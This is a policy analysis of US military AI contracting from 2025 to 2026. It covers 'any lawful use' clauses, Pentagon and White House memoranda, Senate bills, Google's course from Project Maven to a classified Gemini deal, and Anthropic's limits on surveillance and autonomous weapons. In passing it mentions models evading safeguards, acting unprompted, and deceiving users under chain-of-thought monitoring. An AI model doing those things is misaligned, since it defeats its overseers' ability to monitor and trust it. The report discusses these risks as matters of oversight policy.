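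These provisions partly support the argument for influence from inside, because they gave each lab a regular way to warn the military about what its models do badly, which a lab that turned down the contract would not have had. But the labs' role was to advise, and the released provisions give them no veto over how the models are used.

Later versions of the contracts added items for the labs to deliver. The government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's contract for classified networks is the only one of its kind that the government has released, and its "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but their classified agreements are still to come, so we can infer little from its absence.

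Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the labs' limits, because companies with "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The contracts may still be consistent with those red lines, since an autonomous system could be a cargo drone or a software agent that files reports. Outsiders can't check whether they are, because the details are redacted.

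### The memo of January 2026

In an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). The memo was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

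Most of the six pages are about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a model pursues the goals its developers or users intend.

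The order on contracts comes near the end, in a paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth objected there to vendors giving models "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and to vendors restricting how the models are used. He wrote that the Pentagon must have "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

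On a narrow reading, "usage policy constraints" are the legal terms that come with a model. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the phrase also covers technical safeguards, including trained refusals. The wording partly supports her, since Hegseth was describing the models themselves and dealt with contract language in a separate order. However, he attached no deadline or test to the sentence about models and made no official responsible for it. The broad reading is probably a good guide to what the Pentagon would like but not to what any particular contract requires.

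It matters which reading is right because removing a trained refusal requires changing the model, while dropping a contract term does not. The refusal may also be there for an unrelated reason. For example, a military laboratory developing defences against a pathogen has a lawful reason to ask questions that an AI lab's biological-weapons filter would block. On the broad reading, that filter constrains a lawful military application. The Pentagon's demand could then affect a lab's commitments on dangerous capabilities, even though the public dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

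In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) counts eight companies, one more than some early reports. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they agreed to supply their technology "for lawful operational use". That phrase comes from the announcement, and the contracts may contain further limits. Still, companies with quite different published policies accepted the same publicly announced term within four months of the memo, which supports the claim that suppliers must accept the terms the state offers.

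### Reliability, command and the vendor's off switch

Hegseth's memo gives little reason for objecting to a vendor's limits beyond the need for speed. President Trump gave a fuller justification in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump wrote that public trust in the military rests on an unbroken chain of command and accountability, running from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A company's usage policy comes from outside that chain. His other reason is that troops need to know their tools will be available "when they matter most". Agencies must therefore ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system they depend on, or disable or degrade it.

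The demand for "any lawful use" goes further than reliability requires. The worry about reliability is reasonable, because a headquarters that has built its planning around a model can't have the vendor switch it off during a battle. But the Pentagon could deny the vendor that power and still accept limits on use. For example, a contract could ban the mass surveillance of Americans while obliging the vendor to keep the service running during any dispute and take its complaint to court. The military would have a reliable tool and the limit would still exist, though the vendor could only enforce it afterwards.

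A defender of the clause could reply that written limits also create problems. Officers already have to follow the law of war and their own rules of engagement. If eight suppliers each added conditions, someone would have to check which model was allowed to do which job, perhaps in a hurry. This is a good argument for one standard set of terms, but it doesn't settle what they should be, since a standard clause could include or omit a ban on mass surveillance.

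Critics also doubt that the law alone is a high enough standard. Defense One (2026) interprets the clause as meaning that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, with no higher standard for AI. The Pentagon still had an AI-specific rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so a lab that relies on it to keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons is relying on a rule its customer can rewrite. Trump's June memorandum told the Secretary to issue an update within 90 days.

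A reliable model must also give correct answers. In early tests of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. Those tests are old and don't measure how well a language model would do such work, but they show why a commander might want a new model tested in realistic conditions before using it. Such testing is hard to do thoroughly in 30 days.

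### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract" because most of the rules come from agreements between the government and individual companies rather than from statutes. She thinks contracts are badly suited to setting these rules.

Suppose a lab has signed an "any lawful use" contract and learns that an agency is using its model to analyse Americans' personal data in a way that the lab's lawyers consider illegal. The agency's lawyers disagree. The agency doesn't have to wait for a judge, so its view prevails for the time being. In Tillipman's words, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Even if the two sides agreed about the law when they signed, that agreement helps the lab only until the government changes its interpretation.

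The lab can start a formal dispute, but under the standard procurement rules a decision might take months or years, and the agency would keep using the model in the meantime. The usual remedy is money, which is much more useful to a contractor with unpaid invoices than to a lab that wants the agency to stop.

The lab's last resort is to terminate, but it would lose the whole contract over one use that had already happened. It also might not be able to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

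A filter could stop the agency immediately. But it might also block something that the "any lawful use" clause permits, and it is unclear which would then take priority. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's memo indicates how the Pentagon would decide.

The administration is cutting back the standard procurement rules, so the terms each company negotiates matter more. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says, so a clause that only repeats them gives a lab little more than grounds to complain.

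Contracts can set limits quickly, an advantage that Tillipman does not mention. Anthropic was supplying the Pentagon under its two limits before senators introduced any of the 2026 bills on military AI. Some officials will also be reluctant to break a limit that the government has signed. But her main criticism still holds. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the Pentagon can avoid one lab's limit by buying from another.

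### Civilian agencies and the White House

The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, has proposed a similar term for civilian agencies. As Tillipman described the draft in March 2026, AI systems could not refuse to produce outputs or analyses "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". This clause mentions refusals explicitly, so it is less ambiguous than Hegseth's wording. If the agency adopts it, a lab that avoids all military work could face a similar demand when it sells a chatbot to a benefits office. A lab's promise to block dangerous biology questions might also count as a "discretionary" policy if no law requires it.

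Trump signed the national-security memorandum on 6 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. It is in force and replaces a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Besides ruling out vendor control, it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule also covers subcontracts, so a lab could not avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as "operational imperatives", which suggests that officials expected some suppliers to be hard to drop.

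The Arms Control Association considers the memorandum more cautious than Trump's earlier directives, partly because it bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban adds very little, since unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The memorandum also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights against the government, so neither a lab nor a person under surveillance could sue under it.

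The memorandum's provision on vendor control may cause difficulty for labs that have already accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters for classified work, which gives it some power to prevent a use. The memorandum says no company may be able to block the use of a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If that last phrase applies to the whole list, filters that the government has approved are acceptable, but if it applies only to modifying a system, almost any filter under the vendor's control is suspect.

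In October the Pentagon followed up on the other half of Hegseth's paragraph, which concerned ideology. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October with template language for soliciting and enforcing compliance with the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Compliance is mandatory, though each part of the Pentagon can adapt the templates. As Harper describes them, the templates cover what a vendor must disclose about its model, not which uses the vendor may restrict.

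The guidance shows that the administration generally accepts using contracts to shape how a model answers, but objects to letting the vendor decide how. The administration may also struggle to apply its own standard, because neutrality is much harder to define for military judgments than for historical facts. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what "objectivity" would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets.

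### Limits by statute

A statute would avoid the main weakness Tillipman finds in contracts, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also change what every "any lawful use" contract allows, without anyone having to renegotiate.

Congress legislated on military AI three weeks before Hegseth's memo. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Its AI provisions mostly concern management and oversight. Those LawAI highlights include a committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

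In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills that went further. Just Security compares them:

- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill would require testing and review of AI-enabled weapons, with exemptions for some systems that the Secretary judges "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives.
- Adam Schiff's would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.
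- Elissa Slotkin's consists almost entirely of bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States, or to kill without human judgment. The Secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than trained people.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audits of high-consequence uses and notice to Congress, which the Pentagon could delay for security reasons.
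- Mark Kelly's would require weapons designed and tested so that commanders understand what they are doing.
- Kelly and Tom Cotton's would make the Pentagon study whether people who work with AI lose their own skills.

The bills were most likely to become law through the annual defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, using much of the Coons–Reed bill, and that the Republican majority accepted the text. The draft contains the same three bans as Slotkin's bill, without the waiver.

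Two of the bans roughly match Anthropic's two limits. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the surveillance ban as covering the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, which would make it wider than a ban on mass surveillance. However, the Arms Control Association finds the committee's surveillance protections less specific than those in rival bills, so much of their effect would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted them.

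The draft's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It prohibits lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, which has never clearly defined it. The draft also requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. But a weapon that chose and attacked targets by itself might still comply if a person could intervene. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

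None of the bills does much about AI that helps choose targets before a person approves them. Just Security cites reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or about one every 90 seconds. Many people were presumably working in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. The bills don't specify how much time or information an officer needs for an approval to count as judgment. An officer could probably ask a model to rank enemy positions for an airstrike without violating any of them.

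The House took a lighter approach. According to the House Armed Services Committee, its draft paired a framework for deploying models rapidly with an update of the policy on autonomous systems. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, criticizes the House draft for not strengthening the requirements for human control. The later House version would still require the updated policy to cover human responsibility, testing and the ability to intervene, but it would leave the Pentagon to write the rules.

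Senators have also proposed using the Pentagon's buying power to make labs disclose more. Vincent describes a bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights. The companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted, and report serious security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours. The bill was still a proposal in October, but the Senate's defence bill has a section with almost the same title, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

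The Senate was slow to take up its defence bill. On 23 July, its leaders withdrew a motion to begin debate (BillTrack50, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. On that date it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

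## Google, from the 2018 withdrawal to the 2026 classified contract

Google gave up a Pentagon AI project in 2018 after its employees protested, then signed an agreement for classified military work in April 2026. The almost eight years in between are long enough to see what the refusal achieved and why it ended.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its combat forces. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) reported that Google helped the project use machine learning to label people and objects in drone footage so that analysts could review it faster. The footage included thousands of hours from Iraq and Syria, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). A Google spokesperson said that the software only flagged images for a person to review. Some employees thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially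 lethal work, and that Google should stay out of military work altogether.

News of the project spread inside Google in late February 2018. Employees wrote in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war", Common Dreams (2018) reported. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology", according to Fortune (2018). Nearly 4,000 employees had signed by mid-May, and The Express Tribune later put the total at more than 6,400 and reported at least 13 resignations.

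Google's executives resisted for about three months. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended Maven at a staff meeting and then hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Google also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have kept using without Google's help. This resembles the replacement argument, except that the military would have relied on Google's own code instead of another supplier.

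On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Google's algorithms continued to support Maven's operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, according to Lawfare.

### What the 2018 principles ruled out

*AI at Google: our principles*, which Google published that same month, listed applications the company would not pursue. Google would not design or deploy weapons, or anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Two broader items excluded technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

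The employees had asked for much more. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google alone decided what the list's wording meant, and it isn't clear that the list would have excluded Maven. Software that labels trucks in a video doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, though one could argue that it "directly facilitates" injury once an officer uses the labels to choose a target.

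Still, the principles seem to have cost Google some business. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018. By comparison, the Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web.

According to Turner, Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that the lab's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. In 2018 DeepMind's co-founders, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed it.

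### Maven without Google

In Lawfare's account, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended, and a different company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. Palantir had been involved since 2018, as one of several organisations building a platform to display Maven's videos and detections. Its prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System targeting platform. Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a computer-vision company, also joined the project after Google left. AI News (2019) and Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, give the simpler and more usual account that Palantir took Google's place.

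Maven then grew, and the ceiling on Palantir's contract for it passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 every regional combatant command used the platform and the deputy defence secretary wanted to give it stable funding as a "program of record". Toh and Mullins report that the platform has helped with strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

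Maven lost two suppliers in about two years and carried on, which is good evidence that the state will get military AI from someone. But Google was probably much easier to replace than a frontier lab would be today, because several companies could label images in 2018 and only a few can build a frontier model now. The military also kept Google's code during the handover, so the episode shows little about how it would have managed without that code.

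Google's departure may have helped Palantir, but this is hard to establish. Palantir was already working on the display platform while Google worked on detection, and might have won that role anyway. The protest clearly ended Google's own part in Maven, which was a success for employees who mainly wanted not to contribute, but not for those who wanted to keep the technology from the military.

### Returning through the cloud

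The 2018 principles excluded certain uses of AI, but they did not stop Google from renting computing power and software to armed forces. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. The contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said that it does not direct this work at highly sensitive or classified military workloads involving weapons or intelligence. But if an Israeli agency had used Google's cloud for something the principles excluded, Google would have had trouble enforcing them, because it had given up one of its main ways to do so, the right to cut that agency off.

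In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, The Next Web reports. Google also became much less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests over its Israeli contracts, and Pichai reminded staff in a memo that "this is a business", according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. The post announcing the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, criticised the company for reversing its position on military AI.

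Hassabis later told DeepMind staff that nothing about the principles had changed. On his last day at the company, Turner replied that this could not be true, because Hassabis himself had removed the prohibitions from the document.

Hassabis was partly right. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs, described the test for defence work as "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times, which drew on coverage of a recording. The 2018 principles included almost the same test, but they also had exclusions, so Google was supposed to refuse to build a weapon even if it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. After February 2025, only the balancing test remained. Turner objects that a real principle has to bind a company in advance, even in cases where breaking it later looks worthwhile, and a promise to weigh each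 case doesn't do that.

A case-by-case review can still stop a project. On 11 February 2026 Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although it was among the successful entrants. Bloomberg saw records that refer to an internal ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Officially, Google cited a lack of resources. It turned down a weapons project a year after removing its rule against weapons, but the reason it gave publicly did not commit it to refusing such projects in future.

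### The classified agreement

By early 2026 Google was already supplying the military under its July 2025 contract and through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot platform. The new negotiations were about putting Gemini, Google's main AI model, on classified networks. Google proposed contract language barring its use for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses". This account comes from the organisers of a staff letter, quoted in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

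The two sides signed the deal as an amendment to Google's existing contract at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Neither side has published the text. The reported wording comes from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the deal, and Reuters could not verify it at the time.

By that account, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, which here include the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) adds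 that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The sentence about surveillance and weapons is broad enough to include target selection, which Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons did not clearly cover. But its qualification about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the parties did not agree, even in principle, to rule out mass surveillance of Americans when a person supervises it.

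More importantly, "should not" is probably not an obligation. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that legal experts told Fortune the sentence does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. He added that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock warned that the comparison is uncertain because unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine its assurances.

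If the reports are right, Google got limits on both of its subjects into the contract but failed to make either binding. Its technical safeguards also offer little protection, because the customer can ask Google to change the filters.

Google described the arrangement as access to its commercial models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model, and called the terms "industry-standard". API access usually lets the model's developer see the requests. Turner doubts that Google can see them here, and guesses that the model runs on servers inside an isolated military network that sends nothing back to Google.

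If he's right, the contract also affects Google's safety commitments for its models. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, for signs that it is deceiving its users. Turner expects nobody with the right training to do this monitoring on a classified network unless the military builds the expertise itself. The military could do so, and he hopes it will, but Google would then be relying on its customer for a precaution it normally takes itself.

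### The staff campaign of 2026

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He thought Google could easily ignore 100 ordinary engineers but could not easily ignore a few people it would struggle to replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which was unusual for an executive whose own company had said nothing.

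Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for terms that Google could offer instead. It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, but permitted uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed each by up to ten days. If executives overruled it, they would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Hassabis asked for two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received their assessment. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have declined the contract.

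On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to reject classified work entirely. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque", one organiser told AFP. The letter had about 1,000 signatures a week later.

Google kept the contract. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*.

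Turner then resigned. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, that a director who said management had "lost its moral compass" had also resigned. Dean left in August to found a start-up with three colleagues, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). Turner praises him for honouring his 2018 pledge, but admits that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

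*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over Google's American and Israeli military contracts. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed unable to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI and seemed to know little about how it was deployed, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts against its acceptable-use policy and AI principles. Breese reports that Liguori helped force the company to back down on gagging former staff, but that didn't change the contract.

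The campaign failed partly because it was smaller. The 2018 petition eventually had at least six times as many signatures. That comparison exaggerates the difference in employees' opposition, because the earlier petition circulated for months, while in 2026 Google never clearly told its staff about the deal and many didn't know of it. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. She added that after 2018 Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise.

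### Why the refusal ended

Google's rule against weapons lasted a little over six and a half years. The company never ruled out all military work, and its cloud business with governments grew while the rule was in force.

A change in executives' views explains relatively little. Greene defended Maven in 2018, when Google was thought to be a leading contender for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. The company's leaders mostly gave way to their staff rather than deciding that military AI was wrong. The main exception is Hassabis, who had once worried about how Google might use DeepMind's technology in war but by January 2026 was "very comfortable" with Google's approach. According to Turner, Hassabis had tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, and settled for a say in Google's decisions after Pichai refused. Turner thinks the classified contract shows how little influence this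 gave him. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but there is no evidence of it in the reported terms.

Google dropped the rule 11 months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use", so pressure from the Pentagon can't explain the decision. Competition is a better explanation. Google was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in selling cloud services to the government, and it publicly justified the change by pointing to a global race for AI. This evidence suggests that Google returned to military work because it wanted the business, not because it was compelled to. The employees who had imposed the rule had lost most of their power to block such work and could no longer defend the rule.

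The Pentagon's pressure probably explains why the limits in the 2026 contract are so weak. Google had reportedly asked for stronger ones. By then OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the government had shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused them. Google could have afforded to lose the contract, but Turner points out that it had antitrust cases and many other federal contracts to worry about.

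The New York Times reported in March 2026, in a passage quoted by Turner, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google before the new deal because it had dropped Maven in 2018. A former official said that some in the administration feared Google would back out again even if it agreed to broad use. That fear may have made the Pentagon more determined to deny Google a veto, although the Pentagon also wanted "all lawful use" from labs with no such history.

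## Anthropic, from policy exceptions to the refusal of February 2026

Like Google, Anthropic loosened its rules for the military. It did so over about 18 months, but it kept two restrictions and refused to drop them when the Pentagon insisted.

### How Claude reached classified networks

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, believing that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company began in 2023 to seek the partnerships and security approvals it needed for government work. Its usage policy was an obstacle because it barred customers from analysing even lawfully collected foreign intelligence.

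In mid-2024 Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains that these agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats could try to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The company's help page on the exceptions also listed domestic surveillance as still banned. Anthropic would assess the agencies as well as the uses, considering each agency's legal authorities, safeguards against misuse, independent and democratic oversight, and willingness to keep talking to the company.

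In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, running on Amazon's cloud. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that the system was accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret. The arrangement made Anthropic the first frontier lab with a model on the government's classified networks.

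The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) advertised better handling of foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that ordinary Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If the model's training did not lead it to refuse a banned request, the contract was the only remaining safeguard.

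Anthropic reached its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in July 2025. The company announced plans to build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data and to help officials anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Much of the early work was deciding what to build. The military already had Claude through Palantir, so the new contract mattered less to its daily operations than the $200 million ceiling suggests.

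By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the district court. This went well beyond the exceptions of 2024, and also beyond the help page, which still banned malicious cyber operations in December 2025. Few readers of that page would have guessed that Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking, though the company could argue that an authorised military operation is not "malicious".

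### The two limits

On 26 February, chief executive Dario Amodei stated Anthropic's remaining limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) names them as "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He used the second term for weapons that choose and attack their targets with no person involved at any stage.

Amodei's main argument about surveillance was that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable model could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. Amodei thought this was incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Anthropic also told the Pentagon by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than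 its user intended. The company's limit on surveillance did not cover foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and Amodei did not specify in his statement how many people an agency would have to monitor for the surveillance to count as "mass".

His argument about weapons was mostly that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, and that an error could kill American troops or civilians. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

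As AI improves, greater reliability would therefore weaken the case against autonomous weapons, while greater capability would strengthen the case against mass surveillance by making it easier to carry out.

### Venezuela, Iran and the question to Palantir

Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. Two sources told Axios that the military had also used Claude during the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in the preparations for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had been killed.

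Anthropic would not comment on whether the military had used Claude in any specific operation. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have known this, since it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. It may have been relying on assurances from Palantir or the Pentagon.

After the raid, someone at Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir about it. Accounts of the conversation differ:

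- A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software, in a way that implied it might disapprove.
- The Wall Street Journal's version, relayed in Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, was that an employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude.
- Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with Palantir. Amodei told Hegseth that the company had raised no concerns.
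- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of the use.

The district court found nothing in the government's record showing whether the executive was asking about Claude's competence, the law or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before it imposed any penalty that the company had no objection. The evidence shows, at most, that the executive asked an awkward question after the operation.

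The episode still shows a practical problem with contractual limits on classified work. A developer that can't see how the military uses its model has to ask someone, and in this case the Pentagon took the question as a warning that it might lose access.

The military kept using Claude after the relationship broke down. It launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of President Trump's 27 February order to stop using them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Anthropic's complaint. The Journal also reported that Claude had helped with intelligence assessments and identifying targets in the conflict, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting*.

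### From a chatbot platform to an ultimatum

The dispute began in September 2025 over the chatbot platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Several months later, Hegseth's January memo required similar language in every AI contract. The talks soon expanded to all Pentagon use of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon had not previously objected to the two limits and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

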